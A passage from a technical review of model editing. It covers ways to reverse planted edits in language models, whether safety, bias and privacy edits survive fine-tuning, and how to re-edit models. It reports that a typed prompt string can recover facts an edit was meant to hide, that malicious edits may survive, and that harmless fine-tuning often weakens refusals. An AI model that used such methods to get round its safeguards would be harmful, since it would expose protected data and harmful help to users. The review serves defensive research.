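| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

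A mask trained on some edits also works on others, which suggests that edits don't each depend on a separate set of weights. Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress the original fact rather than overwrite it. In their account, the edited layer produces an unusually strong signal, attention in later layers picks it up, and the planted answer displaces the original one. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's contribution to the planted answer was about 35 times the normal level for a fact. The mask removed this spike and most of the extra attention that followed it.

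Leaving the mask in place while making new edits with ROME reduced edit success from 98% to 38%. This suggests that ROME relies heavily on the masked weights but can sometimes work without them.

Another possible explanation for the mask's success is that it might have made the usual answers more likely without recovering any particular fact, since the training and test edits came from the same ten relations, such as a person's mother tongue. Holmov and colleagues checked this by applying the ROME mask to ten new relations. The original answer beat the planted one in 77% of cases in GPT-2 XL, down 5 points, and in 59% in Llama 3.2, down 20 points. The evidence for a mechanism shared by all edits is therefore stronger in GPT-2 XL.

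It is less surprising that much of the original fact survives somewhere in the model, because ROME changes only one matrix, and causal tracing had already suggested that recalling a fact depends on more than one part of the model. The experiments don't establish the stronger claim that these methods can only suppress facts, since between 22% and 40% of top answers still differed from the original model's after the mask was applied.

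The mask had mixed side effects on perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. ROME edits raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, and the mask lowered it to 25.7. For MEMIT edits in Llama 3.2, the mask raised perplexity from 10.8 to 12.5.

Training a mask took about 40 GPU-hours for ROME and 15 for MEMIT, and required the original model and the original answers to the training edits. A defender who has the original model could copy back the old matrix instead, so the mask is more useful when one party trains it and passes it to others who have only an edited copy.

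### Recovering the original answer with a prompt

Both methods so far alter the weights, so they don't show whether the edited model can still give the original answer without further weight changes. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* by changing only the input. Their method, MEMENTO, learns a prefix of 16 vectors and puts it before every question. In one example, an edited model calls a quarterback a midfielder, but answers "quarterback" when the prefix is added.

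They trained each prefix on 1,000 edited CounterFact facts and tested it on 1,000 others, using five editing methods (including MEMIT and AlphaEdit) in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3. With the prefix, the edited model's top answer matched the original model's for 80% of the test facts. The prefix outperformed the shared mask most for MEMIT in Llama 3, where it recovered 84% of the original answers and the mask recovered 62%. In GPT-2 XL, the mask did better for two of the five editing methods.

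The prefix consists of vectors, which an ordinary chat interface doesn't accept, so Baser and colleagues also searched for a text string with the same effect. The string recovered 49%. Finding it requires access to the model's weights, but afterwards anyone can type it and could recover what a beneficial edit was meant to hide, such as personal information.

A single prefix works on facts it wasn't trained on, so it can't simply contain their answers, and it doesn't change the edited weights. This is good evidence that the original facts often remain in the model. But part of the effect may be more general, because a learned prefix also improved factual recall in unedited models, by 53.9% relative to ordinary prompting.

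MEMENTO is more useful for auditing a model than for cleaning it, because the planted answer returns when the prefix is removed. Original answers are often recoverable, but removing an edit doesn't necessarily restore them. Fine-tuning removed the Windows Mobile edit, for example, but didn't bring back "Microsoft".

### Undoing some edits and keeping others

The methods above aim to undo every edit they reach, including beneficial ones. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to undo only chosen edits. They assume the defender has the edited model and a list of the facts to reverse, but not the original model, the original answers or a list of the edits to keep.

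They begin with the same decomposition but don't discard whole components, since one component may hold parts of several edits. Their hypothesis is that each edit occupies only some entries of the strongest u and v vectors. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take the strongest 256 components of the edited matrix in GPT-2 XL, or 512 in the larger models.
2. Give every entry of their u and v vectors a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the entry. All gates start at 0.9.
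3. Train the gates on reworded questions about the listed facts.
4. Rescale each vector to its original length, in training as well as at the end, and rebuild the matrix.

The original model isn't available as a training target, so Jiang and colleagues use a copy of the edited model with all 256 or 512 components removed. This copy has lost the edits and behaves roughly like the original. A penalty discourages changes to the layer's output at any token except the last one of the subject, where ROME and MEMIT store their edits. Without the penalty, the share of other edits that survived in GPT-2 XL fell from 74% to 23%.

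They compared this with global removal, which is the stripped copy itself, and with a simpler alternative that uses AlphaEdit to edit the listed facts back towards the copy's answers. In each test they made 100 edits and tried to undo 50. The table gives the share of targets whose next token matched the original model's, followed by the share of other edits whose next token matched the edited model's:

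| Dataset, model and editing method | Global removal | Selective reversal | Editing back |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, GPT-2 XL, ROME | 95% / 21% | 96% / 74% | 85% / 85% |
| CounterFact, Llama 3, ROME | 79% / 31% | 76% / 84% | 76% / 91% |
| CounterFact, Llama 3, MEMIT | 61% / 24% | 59% / 55% | 59% / 77% |
| CounterFact, Llama 3, AlphaEdit | 51% / 35% | 50% / 57% | 51% / 79% |
| zsRE, GPT-2 XL, ROME | 99% / 4% | 97% / 77% | 99% / 47% |
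| zsRE, Llama 3, ROME | 79% / 4% | 73% / 87% | 61% / 86% |

Global removal preserves less than the 21% in the first row suggests, because the edited and original models already gave the same next token on 21% of these reworded questions. A method that erased every edit would also score about 21%.

Selective reversal clearly separates some edits from others, but editing back sometimes does so better. On CounterFact, editing back kept more of the other edits than selective reversal did in all five models that Jiang and colleagues tested, and in Llama 3 it restored about as many targets. On zsRE, selective reversal usually kept more of the other edits. They suggest that editing back does more damage on zsRE because some subjects appear in several edits. Each figure comes from two runs with 50 targets each, so differences of a few points are weak evidence.

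When there is only one edit to undo, editing back has a clearer advantage in preserving the other edits. For ROME edits in GPT-J, it left 99% of the other edits unchanged, compared with 93% for selective reversal, but it restored slightly fewer targets (77% against 81%).

All these scores come from the reworded questions, which selective reversal also used for training. On the exact prompts that had planted the edits, selective reversal restored only 59% of the ROME targets in GPT-2 XL and 46% in Llama 3 on CounterFact. On the other prompts, the model may have given the planted answer or a third one, and the score doesn't distinguish between them. A defender should test several wordings, including the one most likely to have planted the edit.

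Removing some edits while keeping the others is harder when a model has more edits. With 1,000 AlphaEdit edits in GPT-2 XL, selective reversal still restored 80% of 50 CounterFact targets and kept 76% of the other edits, while editing back restored 79% and kept 89%. With 1,000 MEMIT edits in Llama 3, neither method was usable. Editing back restored no targets, and selective reversal restored 30% while keeping only 28% of the other edits.

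### Direct removal compared with fine-tuning

The methods differ most in what the defender has to know beforehand:

| Method | What the defender needs | Work involved | Effect on other edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Training data | A training run, which may be happening anyway | Weakens them unpredictably |
| Bottom-rank approximation | Which matrices to treat | One decomposition per matrix, no training | Removes most or all of those in the same matrices |
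| Shared mask | Which matrix to treat; to train it, the original model and many practice edits | 15 to 40 GPU-hours, then reusable | Reverses most of them |
| MEMENTO | To train it, the original model and many practice edits | Training a prefix, then adding it to every question | Overrides most of them while in use |
| Selective reversal | Which matrices to treat and which facts to undo | 500 to 1,000 rounds of training the gates | Keeps many, fewer in Llama 3 with MEMIT or AlphaEdit |
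| Editing back | Which facts to undo and an answer to aim for | One more round of editing | Keeps most when there are few edits |

For ROME edits, direct removal looks considerably more effective than fine-tuning. Dropping 15 components by bottom-rank approximation stopped the planted answer in about 94% of Youssef and colleagues' Llama 3 tests, whereas Wen and Zhang's instruction tuning removed about 63% of ROME edits from the same model. The tests differed, because Wen and Zhang put 50 edits into one model and Youssef and colleagues tested one at a time. But bottom-rank approximation also restored the original answer in 80% of cases, which fine-tuning rarely seems to do.

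Fine-tuning still has the advantage of needing no information about the edit. Bottom-rank approximation, as tested, requires knowing which matrix was edited. Selective reversal requires another method to identify the unwanted facts first. Jiang and colleagues took a list of these facts as given, so their results don't include the effect of missing an edit or listing an unedited fact.

None of these results comes from a model fine-tuned between the edit and the reversal, and such training could interfere with reversal. LoRA, for example, adds its own components to a matrix. If some of them are among the strongest, reversing the edit by dropping the strongest components would also remove part of what the model learned from fine-tuning. A mask or prefix trained on freshly edited models might also work less well once fine-tuning has changed the later layers.

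The existing evidence therefore supports reversing an edit before fine-tuning. A company that has already trained a LoRA adapter but hasn't merged it can still work from the original edited weights, because LoRA training leaves them unchanged. It can detach the adapter, reverse the edit, then train a new adapter or test whether the old one still works.

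## Do safety, privacy and bias edits fade too?

Most of the beneficial edits tested so far have been factual, such as the chancellor update. People also edit models to stop them giving dangerous instructions, weaken social stereotypes, remove personal data, and make them decline questions they could answer. Fine-tuning image generators on harmless pictures has partly undone some edits of this kind. No one appears to have published a comparable test on a language model, so the concern that these edits might also fade there is inferred from factual edits and other safety measures.

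### What these edits change

DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring) is a safety method that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, designed to work from a single example. The example consists of a harmful request, an unsafe response and a safe one. DINM runs both responses through the model and picks the layer where their internal vectors are furthest apart:

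ℓ = argmax ‖h_ℓ(safe) − h_ℓ(unsafe)‖

DINM then trains only the second MLP matrix in that layer, the same kind of matrix that ROME edits. The training makes the safe response more probable and penalises changes to the model's answer to an ordinary question. DINM also appends a fixed instruction to every request, so some of the protection may come from the prompt rather than the weights.

Wang and colleagues tested each model immediately after editing, using versions of the original request that changed the harmful question, the wording or both. The share of safe responses rose from 43.5% to 86.7% in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, and from 47.3% to 96.8% in Mistral 7B. Mistral's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 51.2% to 47.5%.

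Some of those safe responses may not be refusals. Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, found that models edited with DINM sometimes just repeat a word, as in "Car. Car. Car.", which a safety classifier rates as safe because it contains nothing harmful. With a strong edit, the outputs of Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Ministral 8B consisted almost entirely of repetition. Only one of the six models they tested, Qwen2 7B, stayed both safe and fluent. This makes it harder to test whether a safety edit survives fine-tuning. If fine-tuning restores a broken model's fluency and harmful answers return with it, the safety score will fall even though the model had never learned to refuse.

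*BiasEdit* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) targets social bias by adapting MEND's approach of training small networks to compute the weight change. The training uses sets of three sentences, such as "Girls tend to be more soft than boys", the same sentence with "determined", and a meaningless version with "fish". The networks learn to make the first two equally probable while leaving the third's probability unchanged. In Llama 3, BiasEdit changes one matrix in each of the last two layers.

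The main measure of bias is how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its counterpart, with 50% as the ideal. In Llama 3, BiasEdit lowered this from 72.3% to 49.2% for gender, from 65.0% to 53.5% for race and from 60.9% to 51.1% for religion. It also reduced how often the model rated meaningful sentences as more probable than meaningless ones, by 10 to 13 percentage points. A model can score 50% by strongly favoring the stereotype in half the pairs and its counterpart in the rest, so fine-tuning could change many individual preferences without moving the score.

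Methods for editing facts can also be used for privacy edits, with a refusal as the new answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Editing as Unlearning* as a form of unlearning, which means making a model lose something it has learned. They edited Llama 2 to decline 40 questions about well-known facts, then measured how much of the correct answer still appeared in its responses, on a scale from 0 to 1. AlphaEdit reduced this overlap from about 0.82 to 0.08 on the questions to forget, but left it at 0.69 on questions the model should still answer. ROME ruined the model, reducing both scores almost to zero. Merging several questions into one edit with a shared refusal made ROME and MEMIT usable.

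These scores come from public facts, and a second set of tests used invented contracts, so neither shows how well the method protects real people's data. A model may also still hold information that it refuses to give, since the learned prefix in MEMENTO recovered many answers that edits had replaced.

### Do the results for facts carry over?

These edits change the model's weights in a similar way to factual edits. DINM rewrites the same kind of matrix as factual edits do, and BiasEdit uses editing networks similar to MEND's. Whatever an edit's purpose, fine-tuning can overwrite the edited matrices, alter the keys that reach them or change how later layers use their output. BiasEdit edits layers near the end of the model, so few later layers can change its effect, but its keys depend on almost the whole model.

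The behaviour is less similar, because a factual edit has to work for one subject, whereas a safety edit has to work for harmful requests on any topic. Each topic produces different keys, and fine-tuning may shift some of them more than others, so the edit might keep working for requests about fraud but stop working for requests about weapons. But a change that responds to something common to all harmful requests might be harder to lose than one tied to a single name.

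The content of the training data also matters more. In most of their fine-tuning runs, Cheng and colleagues used commonsense questions that didn't cover the edited facts. But every example in an ordinary instruction dataset is a request followed by a helpful answer, which trains the model to comply even if none of the examples is harmful. A company's old emails might likewise work against a bias edit by associating managers with men. Data can also reinforce a fix, for example by including polite refusals. The activation-steering experiments suggest that the content matters, since steered behaviour mostly lasted unless the training contradicted it.

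In *Towards Understanding Task-agnostic Debiasing Through the Lenses of Intrinsic Bias and Forgetfulness*, Liu, Afshari and colleagues (2024) tested how fine-tuning data affects bias in a debiased model, although they had reduced the bias by training, not editing. They fine-tuned a debiased copy of BERT, an older language model, on datasets of 100 to 10,000 examples, varying the share of sentences containing words for women from none to all. Fine-tuning usually made the model more biased again and rarely made it less biased. Smaller datasets did less damage. An operator therefore needs to know more than the editing method to predict what fine-tuning will do to a bias fix.

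### Direct tests in image generators

The image-generator study by He and colleagues included two beneficial edits made with UCE (Unified Concept Editing). UCE calculates a change to the matrices that connect the text prompt to the picture, much as ROME and MEMIT calculate changes to MLP matrices. One edit balanced the genders in pictures of six professions, and the other suppressed violence, nudity and other unsafe content. He and colleagues then fine-tuned the edited version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 1,220 pictures in the style of the *Naruto* comics. For the gender edit, they also tried DreamBooth, which teaches a model one subject from a few photographs.

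Their text defines the gender measure so that 0 means balance, but the reported values make sense only as the share of pictures showing the stereotypical gender, with 0.5 as balance. The distances from balance in this table are recomputed from the six professions:

| Fine-tuning | Average share, edited model | Average distance from 0.5, edited model | Average distance from 0.5, never-edited model |
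|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Full | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| LoRA | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| DoRA | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| DreamBooth | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.29 |

Fine-tuning weakened the gender edit, but roughly half to three-quarters of its benefit survived. That result is milder than the paper's general conclusion that edits fail to persist. Large errors in opposite directions also cancel out in the averages. After LoRA, the average share was a near-ideal 0.49, even though the share for teachers had fallen from 0.53 to 0.24 and the share for hairdressers had risen from 0.63 to 0.78. With 30 pictures per profession, each share has a standard error of about 0.09, so smaller changes may be noise.

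The LoRA and DoRA runs also show one way such an edit can weaken. He et al. trained only the text encoder, which turns a prompt into vectors. UCE edits the matrices that receive those vectors, so the training did not change the edit. The edit must have weakened because its inputs changed, which is the image-model equivalent of key drift.

For the safety edit, annotators judged pictures generated from 50 risky prompts. Editing reduced the number of unsafe pictures from 10 to 2, but it rose to 8 after full fine-tuning, 11 after LoRA and 5 after DoRA. The model's built-in filter had also blocked 7 of the edited model's pictures, 4 after LoRA and none after full fine-tuning or DoRA. If blocked pictures count as unsafe, the totals are 9 for the edited model, 8 after full fine-tuning, 15 after LoRA and 5 after DoRA, so only LoRA clearly increased the number. In FLUX, a newer image generator that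 had no blocked pictures, the number fell from 11 to 3 after editing and rose to 7 after fine-tuning, though with only 50 prompts even that rise could be due to chance.

Larger tests show that the method used to remove something matters a great deal. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, applied seven removal methods to Stable Diffusion and then fine-tuned it on other pictures from the same broad category. After removing 100 celebrities, for example, they trained on pictures of different celebrities. This is the closest direct test of a privacy edit, since it measures whether a model can depict a real person again. The table gives the share of test pictures that still showed the removed content, before and after fine-tuning, for four of the methods:

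| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% → 69.3% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

ESD and EraseDiff remove content by training the model, and fine-tuning reversed much of their effect. UCE calculates its edit instead, and fine-tuning hardly changed it, although the edit had never suppressed much of the unsafe content. MACE does both, and its results varied by task. Removed content sometimes came back even when the prompt didn't ask for it. One model that could no longer draw cars drew one after fine-tuning when asked for an aeroplane.

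*Erased but Recoverable* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller version of the same contrast after removing guns from Stable Diffusion and fine-tuning it on four photographs of a dog. With DreamBooth, the rate at which guns reappeared rose from 2% to 24% for ESD and from 8% to 10% for UCE. But on prompts designed to bring guns back, UCE's rate rose from 36% to 48%. An edit can therefore look stable in an ordinary test even though it has become easier to bypass.

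They also proposed a more durable method, which avoids changing 30 of the model's attention heads (separate units within its attention layers) that stay stable under fine-tuning. Without this protection, the figure for their removal method rose from 0% to 34% after DreamBooth. With it, the figure rose from 0% to 6%. Protecting 30 random heads worked about as well in the ordinary test, where the figure rose from 2% to 4%. Choosing the stable heads helped mainly against the adversarial prompts, and most of that advantage existed before fine-tuning.

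These three image studies show that harmless fine-tuning can bring back deliberately removed behaviour, and that an edit's initial success doesn't predict how long it will last. They don't establish how a safety edit in a language model would behave. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that developers of safety and unlearning methods rarely test them against harmless fine-tuning.

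### The nearest evidence from language models

Most language models get their safeguards from safety training rather than model editing. In safety training, developers train a model on many examples of refusing harmful requests. Researchers have tested whether this training survives fine-tuning much more thoroughly than they have tested whether model edits do. For *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (November 2026), Cao, Lyu and colleagues made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using five harmless datasets: three of general or coding instructions, one of school maths problems and one of medical questions.

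In 84 of the 138 versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Nearly all of these versions were trained on instruction datasets. With LoRA, those datasets typically raised compliance by 15 to 22 points, while the maths and medical questions usually changed it by only a few. Full fine-tuning raised compliance more than LoRA did. Llama 3.1 complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before training, 34% to 59% after LoRA on instructions, and 54% to 84% after full fine-tuning on the same kinds of data.

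Repeating a run could also change the result. When Cao and colleagues changed only the random seed, which sets things like the order of the examples, compliance differed by up to 26 points. A fine-tuned model may therefore fail a safety check that another model with the same training data and settings passed.

Maths data isn't reliably harmless either. In Cao and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on it raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in OLMo 2 but left Llama 3.1 almost unchanged. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial damage to Llama 3.1's safety after LoRA training on the same maths dataset, GSM8K. The two studies evaluated safety differently and may have trained the model differently, so knowing which dataset was used isn't enough to predict the outcome.

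Cao and colleagues also tested whether the models had stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained simple classifiers on the original models' internal vectors, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the classifiers separated the two kinds of request as well as before in all 138 versions. At the last token before the answer, the versions with weakened refusals typically kept only 38% of the original separation. These versions still encoded the distinction, but it had less influence on their answers.

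General ability tests can miss such a change. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that training on harmless data made the speech model Kimi-Audio comply with harmful requests 53.5 percentage points more often. Its accuracy on a set of reasoning problems fell by only 5.3 points.

Unlearning is closer to a privacy edit, and its effects can fade as well. *BLUR* (2025) found that models that had unlearned biosecurity material from research articles regained some of it after fine-tuning on general text, and regained more when the new text overlapped with the unlearned material. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a possible reason. If unlearning only makes the old answers less likely, training on a related topic can make them more likely again, even if the training data contains none of them.

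Better methods can prevent much of this. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), JensUn kept accuracy on the unlearned questions at 3% after the model was trained on unrelated data, while the other methods tested were not robust. Another method, ILU, used GSM8K maths problems during unlearning to prepare a model for later training. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that this also protected the unlearning when the model was later trained on other datasets.

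The evidence is mixed on whether safety edits are at least as fragile as safety training. An edit uses far fewer examples and changes far fewer weights, which suggests they are, and Wen and Zhang found that edited facts usually faded faster than facts learned in original training. But in the image generators, UCE's small calculated edit outlasted removals that involved much more training. We have good reason to expect some loss in language models but can't estimate how much. Most of the evidence comes from trained safeguards, so the figure of 84 in 138 is not a failure rate for edits.

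It is even harder to predict whether bias edits will last. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) concludes that biases from a model's original training survive fine-tuning, and that its correction transfers between variants of a model. A bias fix might therefore carry over to a fine-tuned model, but if it fails, the underlying bias might still be there.

### One failure can be enough

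Suppose an operator has removed 100 people's home addresses from a model, and each removal has a 99% chance of surviving fine-tuning. If the removals survive or fail independently, the chance that all 100 last is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In the other 63% of cases, at least one address becomes available again, and a later repair can't undo any disclosure that has already happened. Suriyakumar and colleagues similarly argue that in image generators, even a rare return of removed content can be unacceptable.

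Malicious edits, by contrast, do harm when they survive fine-tuning, and an attacker may need only one to survive. A high survival rate is therefore desirable only for beneficial edits.

No single rate solves both problems. If a model contains one malicious edit and one safety edit, and fine-tuning erases each with probability d, independently of the other, the chance of losing the first and keeping the second is

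d(1 − d)

The chance that fine-tuning gives the operator the desired result, removing the malicious edit but keeping the safety edit, is at most 25%, when d is one half. At d = 0.9, it is only 9%, because fine-tuning usually removes both edits. The odds would be better if malicious edits faded faster than beneficial ones, but the mathematics of editing is the same whatever the intent.

Averages are still useful for low-stakes corrections. If 95 of 100 updated job titles survive, the model is probably better than it was without the updates. A safety edit needs a different measure because users with bad intentions can search for requests where it fails and reuse them. If a model's compliance with harmful requests rises from 1% to 3%, its safety score falls only from 99% to 97%, but three times as many harmful requests work. Filters outside the model can catch some of these failures, but the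 average still doesn't show which safeguards have been lost.

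## When and how to re-edit after fine-tuning

If fine-tuning weakens a beneficial edit, such as an update naming a new chancellor, the operator can make the same edit again. Cheng and colleagues mention this possibility but didn't re-edit any of their models. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that follows the same edits through editing, fine-tuning and re-editing, so the case for re-editing rests on evidence about the separate steps.

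Re-editing a model after fine-tuning is justified only if the original edit mattered, fine-tuning has weakened it, no method requiring less effort would have preserved it, applying it again works, and the side effects are tolerable. Any of these assumptions can be false.

Whether an edit matters depends on what the fine-tuned model is for. A customer-service model may never get a question about the German chancellor, and an old correction may be out of date. But an edit that removed someone's home address matters in any model that strangers can question.

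The loss of edits needs to be measured before re-editing, because many edits survive fine-tuning. GPT-J, for example, kept all 100 of its MEMIT edits on CounterFact, so re-editing it would have added risk for no benefit.

The third premise often fails when one organisation does both the editing and the fine-tuning, because it could have fine-tuned first and edited once.

Some evidence suggests that editing can work on models that have already had further training. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, made 3,000 zsRE edits to instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The AlphaEdit method had an edit success of 64.5% on Llama 3 but 2.7% on Qwen2.5, so an operator can't assume that a method that worked on one fine-tuned model will work on another.

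Re-editing can have side effects because it changes a matrix that still holds other edits, and probably traces of the original edit. Repeated editing can do severe damage, though how much depends heavily on the method.

### The procedure

A cautious operator would work through five steps:

1. Keep a record of every edit, with the prompt, the wanted and original answers, the method and its settings, the reason for the edit, and test prompts that include reworded and neighbouring questions.
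2. Fine-tune the model and save a copy.
3. Run all the test prompts on the fine-tuned model, and drop any edits that no longer matter.
4. Re-edit only the failures, in one batch if the method allows it.
5. Run every test again, including those for surviving edits and for the company's own task. If the model has got worse overall, go back to the saved copy.

A company that downloads an edited model can do this only if the publisher also releases the record. Releasing it may be impossible for privacy edits, since the record contains the information the edits were supposed to hide.

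Edits that survived fine-tuning need to be tested again after re-editing, because new edits can overwrite them. Yang and colleagues divided 1,000 zsRE edits into five groups and trained Llama 3 on one group at a time. By the end, edit success was 96% for the last group but 51% for the first. When they cycled through all 1,000 edits several times, every group finished at 97% or higher.

With AlphaEdit, the operator could protect the surviving edits by computing their keys on the fine-tuned model and including them in the matrix K_p. This follows from the formula but is untested on a fine-tuned model.

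Re-editing can also bring back conflicts between edits. Cheng and colleagues suggest that some emergent edits start working because fine-tuning has erased a competing edit from the same batch. For example, one edit might make "English" more probable as somebody's native language, while another, meant to promote "Russian", makes "English" less probable as a side effect. If the second edit fades, the first can start to work, but restoring the second could then break the first again.

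### Why the old change can't simply go back in

Adding the saved weight change from the original edit to the fine-tuned matrix may not restore the edit, because that change was right for the old key and target value, and fine-tuning may have altered both.

In the key drift example, the edited matrix W′ has rows (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). It maps the drifted key (0.6, 0.8, 0) to (0.8, 0.6), so the old answer has returned.

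The old change is still in the matrix, so adding it again (−1 in the top-left entry and +1 below it) would double it. The output would become (0.2, 1.2), which restores the answer but misses the target of (0, 1). If the key had drifted further, to (0.28, 0.96, 0), doubling the change would give (0.68, 0.56), and the answer would still be wrong.

If fine-tuning has caused rerouting, where a later layer learns to counteract the edit, the matrix may already produce (0, 1) for the right key. The editing formula then changes nothing, because the gap between the wanted and current values is zero. The operator has to search for a new target value that leads to the right answer in the fine-tuned model.

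A proper re-edit therefore starts from the current matrix W′, the current key k′ and a fresh target v∗:

W″ = W′ + (v∗ − W′k′)k′ᵀ / (k′ᵀk′)

Suppose the search again gives v∗ = (0, 1). The gap is (−0.8, 0.4) and k′ᵀk′ is 1, so the change has rows (−0.48, −0.64, 0) and (0.24, 0.32, 0). Adding it to W′ gives rows (−0.48, 0.36, 0) and (1.24, 0.32, 1). The drifted key now produces (0, 1), which restores the fact.

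The re-edit also changed the output for the neighbouring key (0, 1, 0) from (1, 0) to (0.36, 0.32). The first answer still scores highest, so a test that checks only the top answer would miss this, but one more small change could flip the result. The first edit did not affect this neighbour, but fine-tuning has since moved the edited fact's key towards it.

Projection, as in AlphaEdit, can protect the neighbour. A re-edit that can't affect (0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1) gives the rows (−1.33, 1, 0) and (1.67, 0, 1), after rounding. It restores the fact and leaves both neighbours' outputs unchanged. But it raises the sum of the squared entries from 3 to about 6.6, whereas the plain re-edit leaves it at 3.

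Other stored calculations can become outdated, including the covariance matrix in ROME and MEMIT and the projection in AlphaEdit. If fine-tuning has changed the keys they were computed from, they protect directions that the model no longer uses in the same way. MEND's editor networks were trained on the model before fine-tuning, so they may need retraining too.

When several LoRA adapters share one base model, writing a re-edit into the base would change the model for all of them. A rank-one edit has the same form as a LoRA update, so the operator can instead store it in the relevant adapter, as one extra column of B and one extra row of A.

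### The cost across many versions

Repairing one model takes little computing time at the speeds that Youssef and colleagues cite, about 17 seconds per edit with MEMIT and under 0.7 with MEND. But if a company had to repeat 200 edits in each of 50 fine-tuned versions, MEMIT would need about 47 hours of computing and MEND less than two. If MEND's editor networks also had to be retrained for every version, which can take up to a day each time, MEND would need far more computing time than MEMIT.

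These figures vary with hardware and software. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) took four and a half minutes to make ten MEMIT edits to Llama 2 and 40 minutes to make 100. They estimated that 10,000 edits would take about 120 hours on one graphics processor.

Re-editing may take more staff time than computing time, because somebody has to maintain the record of edits, decide which ones still matter and investigate those that fail twice. The next round of fine-tuning can also undo the repair.

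### Damage from repeated edits

Researchers often test an editing method by making one edit, measuring the result and resetting the model. A model in use isn't reset after each edit. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) describes how small unintended changes then accumulate and how later edits can partly overwrite earlier ones.

Li and colleagues measured the damage by making CounterFact edits one after another and testing general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam (all figures are percentages):

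| Model and method | No edits | 50 edits | 100 edits | 500 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, ROME | 45.9 | 27.0 | 0.1 | – |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 45.9 | 45.7 | 44.3 | 0 |
| Llama 2, MEND | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.8 | 45.8 |
| Mistral 7B, ROME | 62.3 | 38.6 | 0 | – |
| Mistral 7B, MEMIT | 62.3 | 62.1 | 24.6 | 0 |

Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so a score near zero means the model no longer produces usable answers. After very long sequences of edits, the models replied with empty strings or random characters.

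MEMIT can make thousands of edits at once but collapsed after 500 edits made one at a time, which is a good reason to re-edit failures as a batch. The number of edits still grows with each round, and five rounds that each repeat 200 edits add as many as an original set of 1,000. Fine-tuning between rounds might repair some of the damage, but these experiments did not include it.

MEND's flat scores may partly reflect edits that never took hold. When Cheng and colleagues used MEND to make 1,000 or more CounterFact edits, edit success was below 1% in all four models. Unedited models usually score higher than that, so something may have gone wrong in those runs. Operators should still check that an editing method that appears harmless is actually making the edits.

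*Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) traces the damage from locate-then-edit methods to overfitting on the edited facts and to disproportionate growth of the numbers in the edited matrix. Larger numbers give the edited layer more influence over the output, which helps the model produce the new facts but distorts everything else that passes through the layer. The projected re-edit in the small example shows how one repair can enlarge a matrix.

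The evidence on safety is weaker. Li and colleagues conclude from two benchmarks that even a few dozen edits can compromise safety. One benchmark, TruthfulQA, tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions. The chat version of Llama 2 scored 30.2% on it before editing, 25.0% after 50 ROME edits, 28.2% after 50 MEMIT edits, and 29.5% after 1,000 MEND edits.

ToxiGen, the other benchmark, tests whether a model can recognise hate speech. Its results are hard to use because severe damage can raise the score. Many of the badly damaged models scored exactly 43.33% or 56.67%, which add up to 100%, as they would if some models gave one label to every example and the rest gave the other.

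Neither benchmark measures whether a model complies with harmful requests. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) measured how often Llama 2's chat version gave harmful responses before and after ROME edits. The rate rose in four of seven comparisons, by up to 12 percentage points, and fell in the other three, by up to 25. The effect of factual edits on safety is therefore unpredictable, and an operator who re-edits a model should repeat its safety tests even when the edits are unrelated to safety.

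### Do newer methods help?

Yang and colleagues compared several methods after 3,000 edits, without teacher forcing. Each cell below gives edit success on zsRE, followed by the average score on five tests of general ability (all figures are percentages):

| Method | Llama 3 | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | – / 57.3 | – / 44.8 | – / 58.5 |
| MEMIT | 26.2 / 25.7 | 24.3 / 18.1 | 39.6 / 47.9 |
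| AlphaEdit | 64.5 / 54.7 | 3.3 / 15.1 | 2.7 / 16.3 |
| RLEdit | 66.7 / 57.4 | 26.1 / 21.3 | 54.6 / 60.7 |
| UltraEdit | 34.9 / 55.9 | 40.4 / 44.2 | 40.1 / 59.3 |
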